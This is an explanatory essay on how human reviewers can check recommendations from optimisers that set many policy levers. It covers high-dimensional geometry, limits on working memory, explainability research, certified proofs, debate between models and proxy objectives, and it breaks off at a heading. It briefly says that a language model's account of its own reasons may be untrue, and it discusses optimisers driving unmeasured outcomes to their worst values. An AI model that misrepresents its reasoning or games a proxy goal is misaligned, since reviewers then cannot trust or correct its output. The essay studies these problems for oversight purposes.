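# Understanding and Checking Recommendations from Systems That Optimise over Many Variables

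## What the system does and why people cannot picture it

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the values of a group of quantities that give the best score on a formula. Airlines use it to match crews to flights, and grid operators use it to decide which power stations to run. Economic policy can take the same form, with a government choosing tax rates, subsidies, fees and spending to get the outcomes it wants on a limited budget. Economists have solved small versions of this problem by hand for decades. Software can work on far more quantities at once, from ten to a hundred, and may find a combination that no official would have thought of.

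A person, here called the reviewer, then has to accept or reject the recommendation. The reviewer did not carry out the search and usually could not have, but will have to answer for the decision. Ellie Dobson, then director of data science at the firm Arundo Analytics, made this point about interest rates in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). If something went wrong, she said, "the Bank of England can't say, 'the black box made me do it'".

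### A region with a hundred levers

Imagine a regional government that lets a system propose settings for up to 100 quantities: the property tax rate, the childcare subsidy, bus fares, clinic opening hours, parking charges, building fees and so on. Each quantity that the system may set is a *lever*. A full set of lever settings is a *plan*. The system returns one plan and one promise, which is that average household income after tax will reach €31,200 in five years instead of €30,000, a gain of 4%. (The region and its figures are invented.)

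The system predicts what a plan will do using a *world model*, which is a set of equations or a trained network. It scores each plan with a formula called the *objective*, here average household income after tax in the fifth year. The *optimiser* is the part of the system that searches for the plan with the highest score. Every plan must meet certain limits, called *constraints*. In the region, spending may not exceed revenue and no tax rate may exceed its legal maximum.

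An *interaction* is a case where the effect of one lever depends on the settings of others. Suppose a bigger childcare subsidy on its own adds €40 a year to the average household's income, and a bigger training grant on its own adds €20. Together they add €110. The extra €50 comes from combining the two, because many parents cannot take up a training place until someone looks after their children.

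Finally, a *side effect* is a change in something people care about that the objective does not include. If incomes rise while more patients miss hospital appointments, the score reflects only the incomes, so nothing steers the search away from the missed appointments.

### A smaller system that exists

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy. Four or ten simulated people gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, while a neural network called the planner sets their income tax. For each of seven income brackets, the planner either leaves the marginal rate unchanged or sets it to one of 21 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. There are therefore 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible tax schedules.

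Both the planner and the simulated people learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. In one version the planner's reward is equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins, and equality runs from 0, when one person holds them all, to 1, when everyone holds the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the method's instability to the fact that each side keeps changing the conditions the other is learning to cope with. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this partly by exposing the simulated people to highly random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

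In a simpler economy where theory gives the right answer, the system found it. In the four-person economy with trade, its tax schedule scored more than 12% higher than the standard formula from tax theory on equality multiplied by productivity. The schedule had an odd shape, with marginal rates highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the environments were too complex for anyone to explain such schedules intuitively.

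The researchers did trace one of the interactions. Only the most skilled person earned enough to pay the rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins, yet when that rate went up, the two least skilled people earned less. The top earner bought less wood and stone, so prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled people made their living selling those materials. One interaction like this is easy to follow, but the researchers could not explain the whole schedule, even though it had only seven rates. Their verdict reflects only what they could put into words, so someone else might be able to do better.

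They also wrote that the results were not ready to use as real policy. Other projects have built some of the other pieces the region would need. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaces simulated people who follow fixed rules with ones driven by language models, and adjusts tax rates in response to them. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated method to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax interventions, which is closer to grading a list of proposals than to searching for settings.

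### Counting the plans

If each of the region's levers has just three settings (lower, as now, or higher), one lever gives three plans, two give nine, and *d* levers give 3ᵈ. Ten levers give 59,049 plans. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would finish in about 25 working weeks, which is tedious but possible. A hundred levers give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second for a year would score roughly one in every 10³¹ of them.

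Three settings is also a coarse choice. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) calculate in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a finer grid, with neighbouring points a hundredth of the range apart, needs 100 points in one dimension and 10¹⁰ in five. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The optimiser can search a very large set of plans without checking each one. It may start from some plan, estimate which small changes would raise the score, make them and repeat. Or it may use known structure in the equations to rule out very large groups of plans at once. Because the search reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, the recommended plan is the best of those it reached, unless the structure of the problem supports a stronger claim.

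### What charts leave out

Breaking a plan into pieces small enough to draw works only when there are few levers. A chart can show the score for every combination of two levers, such as the childcare subsidy and the training grant. Ten levers make 45 pairs, and a reviewer could look at 45 charts. A hundred levers make 4,950 pairs. At a minute per chart, reviewing them would take more than 80 hours, and the reviewer would have forgotten the first charts by the time they reached the last.

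There is a worse problem than the number of charts. One can always write the predicted score as a sum:

score = baseline + effects of single levers + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

Each term is the amount that the smaller groups don't account for. In the childcare example, the pair's term is 110 − 40 − 20 = €50. Charts of pairs can show the first three parts of the sum, but they can miss effects that involve three or more levers. With 100 levers, there are 161,700 triples and nearly four million groups of four.

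Three changes could together cause a harm that no two of them would cause. Suppose the plan cuts the subsidy for rural buses, shortens the hours of village clinics and raises the parking charge at the central hospital. Any two of these changes still leave patients one way to get care: walking to the village clinic, taking the bus to the hospital, or driving there and parking cheaply. With all three, the poorest patients stop coming, and 6,000 appointments a year are missed. If the reviewer asked for charts of missed appointments, each changing two levers and leaving the other 98 at today's settings, all 4,950 charts would be flat because none would include all three changes.

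Charts drawn around the recommended plan would show this particular harm, but not the reverse case. If any one of three new fees is enough to close the region's only ferry, and the plan introduces all three, then removing any two would not keep the ferry open, so every chart would again be flat.

How many of these groups matter in a real economy is an empirical question. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses a model in which a government divides resources among policy issues and spillovers pass from one issue to another through a network. With 100 issues, such a network could have 9,900 one-way links, each joining only two issues. Most of these links may be negligible and the plan simple, but the reviewer cannot assume so in advance.

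### The shape of the space

Mathematicians treat each lever as an axis, or *dimension*, so that a plan becomes a point. If every lever has a lowest and a highest allowed setting, the plans for two levers fill a square, those for three fill a cube, and those for 100 fill a 100-dimensional cube. At the centre, every lever is halfway along its range. In high dimensions, most plans lie close to the cube's surface, not around the middle, where people naturally imagine them.

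To see how wrong, put a ball inside the cube, just large enough to touch every face. In two dimensions the ball is a circle and covers 79% of the square. In three it fills 52% of the cube. The general formula for the share is

π^(d/2) ÷ (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ extends the factorial, so that for ten dimensions Γ(6) is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The share is then about 306 ÷ (1,024 × 120), or 0.25%. By 20 dimensions, the cube is already 40 million times larger than the ball, a figure that *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) uses to show how quickly the effect sets in. For 100 dimensions, *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) gives the volume of a ball of radius one as 2.368 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The cube around it has a volume of 2¹⁰⁰, so the ball fills about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the space.

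This happens because every lever adds to a plan's distance from the centre, which is the square root of the sum of the squared moves. If the distance from the middle of a lever's range to its end is one unit, the ball holds the plans whose squared moves add up to no more than one. A single lever can go all the way to its limit if the others stay in the middle, but if all 100 move equally, each can go only a tenth of the way. The squared moves of a plan picked at random add up to about 33, so it lies nearly six units from the centre, well outside the ball.

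| Levers | Plans with three settings each | Pairs | Triples | Share of the cube inside the ball | Share of plans with at least one lever very near a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 52% | 14% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 45 | 120 | 0.25% | 40% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 4,950 | 161,700 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 99.4% |

("Very near" here means within the last twentieth of the way from the middle of the range to its end.)

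Roughly speaking, most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies towards its corners. Bandeira and colleagues' slogan is that most of it lies in the corners, but according to *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021), little of the volume is close to any actual corner. A corner is a plan with every lever at one extreme or the other. In 100 dimensions, the corners are ten units from the centre, while the typical plan is six units away. The typical plan has a few levers almost at their limits and most of the others some way off centre, in a mixture with no simple description.

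An optimiser may well choose a more extreme plan than one picked at random. If raising a variable always raises the score, the optimiser will keep raising it until it reaches a constraint.

This geometry matters when judging a world model. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (2016) gives the example of a numerical method that works well throughout a region except near the boundary. Because almost all of the region is near the boundary, the method works well in only a small part of it. The regional government's records come from years when officials kept most levers close to their usual settings. A world model that fits those years well has been tested in only a tiny part of the cube, and the recommended plan probably lies outside that part.

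### How many variables a person can hold in mind

Geometry explains why nobody can picture the space of plans, but whether a person can grasp a single plan they are shown is a question for psychology. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) looked for the point at which people lose track of an interaction between variables. Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up results on an everyday topic and an incomplete description, and participants chose the wording that matched the graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of reading this kind of data.

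One topic was cakes. People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, which is a two-way interaction. A third variable, perhaps whether the cake has icing, changes how much stronger the preference is, and a fourth changes the effect of the third. Every variable had only two values. In the main comparisons, the researchers compared two two-way problems with one three-way problem, and two three-way problems with one four-way problem. They kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could, so that a drop in performance would come from the interaction itself and not from a busier page.

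Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and on a five-way problem participants did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that confidence fell as well, and quotes one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford worried that while some people then give up, others may slip into a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. The second outcome is worse for a reviewer, because they feel they have understood the problem.

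The experiment with thirty people reading cake graphs does not settle what a finance ministry can do, because it measured how many variables people can relate to one another at once, not how many they can deal with. Someone who reads a budget with 100 lines never has to hold all 100 in mind together. People also group things. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the limit of short-term memory at about four chunks, against an older estimate of seven, and a chunk can be large. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on this disagreement and still describe how to measure the limit as a matter of debate. A reviewer who thinks of twelve transport levers as "cheaper buses, dearer parking" has turned twelve items into one or two. This grouping helps unless something important depends on how a lever inside the group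 combines with one outside it, as happened in the case of the missed appointments.

Paper and software let a reviewer handle still more variables. The five-way result describes a person working in their head on one graph at a time, whereas a reviewer has weeks, can write things down and can run the world model with any combination of settings. These aids bring errors of their own. *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* notes that people often misread graphs and that researchers do not agree on the best way to draw them.

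### Two difficulties that come apart

The number of possible plans is a separate problem from the way the parts of a plan depend on one another. If the effects of the region's 100 levers simply added up and there were no budget limit, there would still be 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans, but 201 runs of the world model would be enough to find the best one. That is one run for today's settings and two more for each lever, with only that lever changed. A reviewer could repeat those runs in an afternoon and read the answer as 100 small decisions.

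Five levers with three settings each give 243 possible plans. A reviewer can easily score all of them and confirm that the recommended plan scores highest. But if the effect of each lever depends on the other four, the reviewer may still have no idea how the levers work together.

When a system has searched a large number of options, reviewers need evidence they can check without repeating the search. They need ways to probe or simplify a result whose parts are entangled, but first they need some agreement on what would count as understanding it. A plan for 100 levers may well present both problems, and a reviewer who solves one can easily believe they have solved both.

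Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, gave Scientific American a bleaker view. He compared people facing modern algorithms to people meeting aliens whose eyes have receptors for a fourth colour, and who could hardly explain to us what they see. The comparison partly fits the five-way case. But unlike a fourth colour, each of the region's 100 levers has a name, a unit and a present setting, and the reviewer can change any of them and run the world model again.

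## What it would mean to understand a recommendation

A reviewer who can change any lever and run the world model again still has to decide what to look for. Someone who wants to "understand the plan" may be asking any of four questions:

- Is the plan the best one for the stated problem?
- Why this plan and not that one?
- What else will change?
- When would the plan stop being right?

Each needs its own evidence, and a person can answer one without being able to answer the rest.

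### Four questions about one small choice

Suppose part of the region's budget can pay for either of two packages. One combines the bigger childcare subsidy with the bigger training grant and adds €110 a year to the average household's income. The other is a road programme that costs the same and adds €90. The system recommends childcare and training.

An accountant can confirm that this is the better choice by comparing 110 with 90, without knowing anything about parents or roads. With 100 levers, nobody can compare all the scores, but for some kinds of problem the optimiser can supply a *certificate*, a short proof that a plan is optimal for the stated problem, which anyone can check without repeating the search. Like the accountant, a reviewer with a certificate knows that the plan is best but may not know why.

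On their own, the subsidy adds €40 and the grant €20, which together is less than the roads would add. Combining them adds another €50, because many parents need childcare before they can train, and this puts the package ahead of the roads. A council member who knows this can defend the choice to the roads department.

The recommendation would be wrong if that extra turned out to be less than €30, because 40 + 20 + 30 = 90, so at least 60% of the predicted €50 has to appear. An analyst could find this threshold by lowering the €50 in the world model until the recommendation changes, without knowing what the €50 consists of. But that analyst couldn't tell the council what evidence to watch for, such as a survey showing that most of these parents already have a grandparent minding the children.

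None of this shows what else will change. The full plan also includes the bus, clinic and parking changes that together make patients miss 6,000 appointments a year. Those missed appointments are not counted in the €110 or the €90, so the accountant, the council member and the analyst could all do their work correctly without learning about them. A hospital manager might see the problem at once, even with no view on whether the plan maximises income.

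People working on real projects end up with the same partial knowledge. Zheng and colleagues, for example, could score a tax schedule but could not explain it.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay on why countries still need mathematicians, has a similar list of questions. Someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, how the recommendation could still fail, and whether the system answered the question it was given. Pointing to the model's output doesn't answer these questions, and a fluent explanation in English may not answer any of them either.

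### Whether a complete explanation is possible

Some writers think the reviewer will never get a full answer for certain decisions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. For example, a neural network might approve or refuse loans based on 100 facts about the applicant. A list of all 100 facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the reviewer. An explanation that named only the one or two most important facts would be easy to follow, but it would leave out the others that contributed, and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

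Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model it explains and keep everything relevant, like a zipped file that loses nothing. But there are 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. Identifying one of the region's 5 × 10⁴⁷ plans takes about 159 yes-or-no answers, and hardly any of those plans have a description much shorter than that.

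This result is weaker than it looks, because the count covers all possible strings, while an optimiser chose the recommended plan for its high score. In an economy where childcare and training go together, such a plan may have a short description, such as "make it cheaper for parents to work". It may also have none, and we can't tell which by counting strings. Besides, the plan is only a page of settings, and it is the reasoning behind them that is long.

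Most reviewers also don't need 100% accuracy, but it matters what the explanation leaves out. Suppose that 12 levers still produce €1,080 of the €1,200 gain when the other 88 go back to today's settings. An explanation that mentions only those 12 covers 90% of the gain, which may be enough to show why the system chose this plan. But the bus subsidy, the clinic hours and the parking charge add little to income, so they are probably among the 88. A summary ranked by income would then leave them out, along with the missed appointments.

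Yampolskiy's companion idea, incomprehensibility, is that people may be unable to follow some accurate explanations. A chess program can show that giving up its queen leads to a forced checkmate in 12 moves, and a patient player can check that. Other proofs may be too long for anyone to get through. Engineers could in principle turn any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand. Yampolskiy also warns that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative. That conclusion depends on explanations being the only way to notice, but people also catch bad advice by testing it or by watching what happens when others follow it.

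### Opacity depends on who is asking, and what

In an earlier debate among philosophers of science about computer simulation, Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know them all. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. If one run of the region's world model takes a billion steps of arithmetic, a reviewer checking one step a second without stopping would need almost 32 years.

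Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, split Humphreys's condition in two. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them, or may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time available. Saving every intermediate result would give the region's reviewer access, but checking them would still take 32 years. Durán and Formanek also discuss Julian Newman's objection that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, because well-built programs come in modules that people can inspect one at a time. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because modules work by hiding their details from one another. Newman's advice is still worth following for a world model because it makes mistakes inside a module easier to find, though not harms that arise from three modules together.

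*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) proposes that an element of a system is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Relevance then depends on the question as well as the person. A reviewer with a certificate can ignore every step of the search when asking whether the plan is best. When asking how the plan could stop being right, they may need only one number, the share of parents who would take up a training place. This works only if the system contains such a number. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a further kind of opacity that Humphreys later described in neural networks, where quantities inside the network may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

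### Relying on a system because it has worked

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosophy of scientific instruments, and Ian Hacking's discussion of microscopes, to make the familiar point that trust in a method need not rest on knowing how it works. Medicine has stronger examples. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and argues that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation.

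Durán and Formanek turn this attitude into a theory, *computational reliabilism*, which holds that a researcher may justifiably believe the result of an opaque process if the process is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) applied the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, adding that a result's trustworthiness is not by itself enough reason for a doctor to act on it.

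Only some of this evidence could exist for a plan that one region will try once. Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and programmers can do that as well for this plan as for any other. Validation means comparing predictions with measurements, but the measurements come from years when most levers were near their usual settings. Robustness analysis means varying the assumptions to see whether the result survives. It takes little effort and would reveal the €30 threshold, but it cannot reveal an error that every version of the model shares. Economists can judge whether the parts look plausible, but they can say less about a combination that nobody has tried.

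That leaves the history. The plan has none, though the system might have one if other regions had used it. Suppose the system has produced *n* plans and all of them worked. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. For 20 successes the limit is 14%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 successes. Each of the region's plans needs five years to show a result, so one region trying them in turn would need a century for the first 20. Pooling results across regions would be quicker, but it works only if their economies and plans are similar enough to count as repeats of the same trial. A reviewer of an unusual plan has most reason to doubt that similarity.

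Millions of people took the same drug in London's example of aspirin, and doctors could stop giving it to a patient who reacted badly. A one-off plan has neither advantage, so the reliabilist case for it depends mostly on checks of the software and the model rather than on experience with the plan.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model of the first one. If the two agreed everywhere, nobody would need the original. So they disagree somewhere, and the user generally can't tell where. Rudin recommends instead building a model that people can read from the start, and maintains that such models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables.

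The region's levers are meaningful variables, so the advice suits it. A readable world model would have a line for the interaction between childcare and training, and a reviewer could ask a nursery manager whether that line sounds right. This would help the reviewer judge when the plan would stop being right.

An interpretable model is less help in explaining why a particular plan won. Rudin's argument is mainly about predictions, where a model takes one case and returns one score. A plan comes from a search run on top of a model. A world model might consist of 100 single effects and 4,950 pair effects, all stated in euros. At ten seconds a line, a reviewer could read it all in two working days, but the winning combination would still depend on all 5,050 lines and the budget at once.

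### Certain and none the wiser

Mathematics in 2026 has produced very clear cases of people knowing that something is true without understanding it. One is small enough to check by hand. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), printed the counterexample. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move every point of a space to a new position. If the formulas scale volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it held, then other polynomials can always undo the move, so no two points can land in the same place. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the counterexample moves the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

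P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

The factor is −2 everywhere, which a student can confirm with routine calculus. The formulas send the point (1, 0, 2) to (2, 6, 0). They also send (0, 6, −142) there, because P = −142 + 36 × 4 = 2, Q = 6 and R = 0. Two different points go to the same place, so the conjecture is false. A reader can verify this within minutes and still have no idea why the conjecture fails or how anyone would come up with such formulas.

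Longer proofs need software such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI announced a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a problem about the geometry behind optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts believed the result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. That is reasonable, and a reviewer who accepts a plan because it comes with a certificate does nearly the same thing.

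After such a check, people still have to confirm that the statement proved is the one intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Sometimes the statement is too long to read with confidence. The formal classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

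The region's reviewer faces the same gap on a more manageable scale. An objective and a few dozen constraints fit on several pages, and somebody should read them line by line. As Park puts it, a valid proof can still "rest on false premises, optimize the wrong objective," or answer a badly specified question.

Some mathematicians think that certainty of this kind misses the purpose of their work. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could destroy fertile ground. Timothy Gowers (2026) replied in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems while others solve problems in order to understand, and he did not want to call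 either temperament wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind called understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan agreed with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics but pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding the output of papers.

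A finance ministry doesn't set bus fares to gain insight, so the medallists' objection doesn't carry over directly. The ministry has a more practical reason to want understanding, which is to know what to check. A proved theorem stays true whether or not anyone understands it, so Nguyen's "luxury" seems fair in that case. A certified plan is a theorem about the world model, and whether it holds in the region depends on things like the grandparents. A reviewer who doesn't know which assumptions the result depends on won't know which ones to check.

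### A test for explanations

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps them predict what the system will do and catch its mistakes. To measure prediction, an evaluator can change part of the problem and ask the reviewer what the system will now recommend. For example, if the extra income from combining childcare with training fell to €25, the package would add €85, and a reviewer who has followed the explanation should answer "roads". To measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes, the evaluator can plant known errors in some plans and count how many of those plans the reviewer rejects, along with how many sound plans they wrongly reject.

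Testing whether an explanation helps reviewers requires counting their decisions on both flawed and sound plans. Suppose reviewers see ten of each. Without an explanation, they reject four flawed plans and one sound one. With an explanation, they reject three flawed plans and no sound ones. They judge 13 of the 20 plans correctly in both cases, so the explanation has made them more willing to accept plans without making them better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

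Something like this happened in an experiment reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

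Showing people how a system works can help them predict its output but make them worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its workings or only its answer. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its answers. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, as it did with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. If displaying a handful of weights can distract people from an odd bathroom count, there is some reason to doubt that a dashboard for 100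 levers would help them catch errors.

Those models were simple. Today's systems produce fluent explanations, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, since they then had something to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. A model's account of its own reasons may also be untrue.

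Help from an opposing system looks more promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read. Two language models that could read it argued for opposite answers and quoted passages in support. The human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. That 60% baseline is easy to beat, and each question had a right answer in the text, whereas no economic plan comes with one. Still, the judges were in much the same position as a reviewer who cannot repeat the search.

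All these participants made quick judgements on small tasks, so a reviewer with a staff and weeks to work should do better. The staff can still copy the useful part of the design. The government could give a second team its own access to the world model and the job of arguing for rejection, and have it support each objection with a run that the reviewer can repeat. That team might well ask what happens to a patient in a village with no bus.

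## Checking the goal the system was given

The region's score counts only income, so the patient in a village with no bus has no effect on it. The reviewer therefore checks the goal before studying the recommendation. The reviewer lists what people care about, compares the list with the objective and the constraints, and marks whatever appears in neither. Nearly every objective in economic policy is a *proxy objective*, or proxy, meaning that it stands in for what people care about but captures only part of it.

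### A diet of vinegar

In the 1940s the economist George Stigler tried to find the cheapest diet that would keep an adult healthy for a year. He had 77 foods to choose from, at 1939 prices, and nine nutritional minimums to meet. Nobody had a method for solving such a problem exactly, so he used shortcuts and arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans that cost $39.93 a year. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators solved the same problem to test the simplex method, a procedure for optimising linear formulas that the mathematician George Dantzig had just invented. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that the work took about 120 man-days and that the cheapest diet cost $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's.

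Hardly anyone would choose to live on this diet. The objective included only cost and the constraints included only nutrients, so neither accounted for taste. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* describes a later remedy of estimating how much people like each food from how often they eat it and in what amounts, then maximising total liking within a budget.

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals. He had data on more than 500 foods and set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel full, so he had the computer maximise the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. The first diet was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His source listed vinegar as containing no water, so its full weight counted towards the objective.

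Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he describes as the origin of upper limits on variables in linear programming. The program then recommended two pounds of bran a day and, once he had capped the bran, two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took over the menu, using the program's better suggestions, and he lost 22 pounds.

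The vinegar came from an error in the data, and so in the world model. The other problems came from a goal that left things out. Capping one food at a time did little good because the program replaced each capped food with a similar one that scored well for the same reason. A limit on total salt would have dealt with bouillon and every other salty food at once. Similarly, if a plan for the region would close the ferry, a rule that the ferry must keep running is better than a cap on one of the three fees that threaten it.

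Dantzig also had two advantages over the region's reviewer. He was going to eat the diet himself, and 200 bouillon cubes look absurd to anyone. Closing a village clinic two hours earlier doesn't look absurd, and perhaps nothing else in the plan does.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is not obviously true. It argues that extreme values are likely when the optimiser pushes the variables in the objective to values that would never arise naturally, and less likely when those variables only have to reach some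 plausible value. By that reasoning, asking for an average income of at least €30,500 is less likely to push other variables to extremes than asking for the highest average income possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the worry into mathematics. Their model describes the world by a list of *attributes*, which are things people would like more of, such as income or kept hospital appointments. (Attributes are outcomes, not levers.) The model has four parts:

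- The true value of a state of the world rises with every attribute.
- The cost of a state also rises with every attribute, and only states within a fixed limit are possible. This stands for the shared resources that all the attributes draw on.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with the attributes it counts and ignores at least one of the others.

The system changes the world step by step, always within the limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go. By Theorem 1, if the world settles down, every uncounted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, suppose the system has stopped while some uncounted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources without changing the score. Spending those resources on a counted attribute would raise the score, so the system had not reached the highest score.

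An example with 100 attributes shows the size of the effect. Suppose a region's true value is the sum of its 100 attributes, none of which can fall below 0. Resources are limited so that the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, which means each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. The region starts with every attribute at 1, which uses all the resources and gives the highest possible true value, 100. An optimiser then takes over with a proxy that includes only 25 of the attributes.

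| Each counted attribute | Each uncounted attribute | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.90 | 31.3 | 98.9 |
| 1.50 | 0.76 | 37.5 | 94.8 |
| 1.75 | 0.56 | 43.8 | 85.7 |
| 1.90 | 0.36 | 47.5 | 74.5 |
| 2.00 | 0.00 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

True value halves as the score doubles. It falls by about 5 units over the first half of the gain in score and by about 45 over the second half. No other route would lose less true value, since each state on this one has the highest true value possible at its score. Anyone who looked only at the score would see steady improvement from top to bottom.

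Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers count only the first two because the others are harder to measure. True value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers count.

### When the harm is certain

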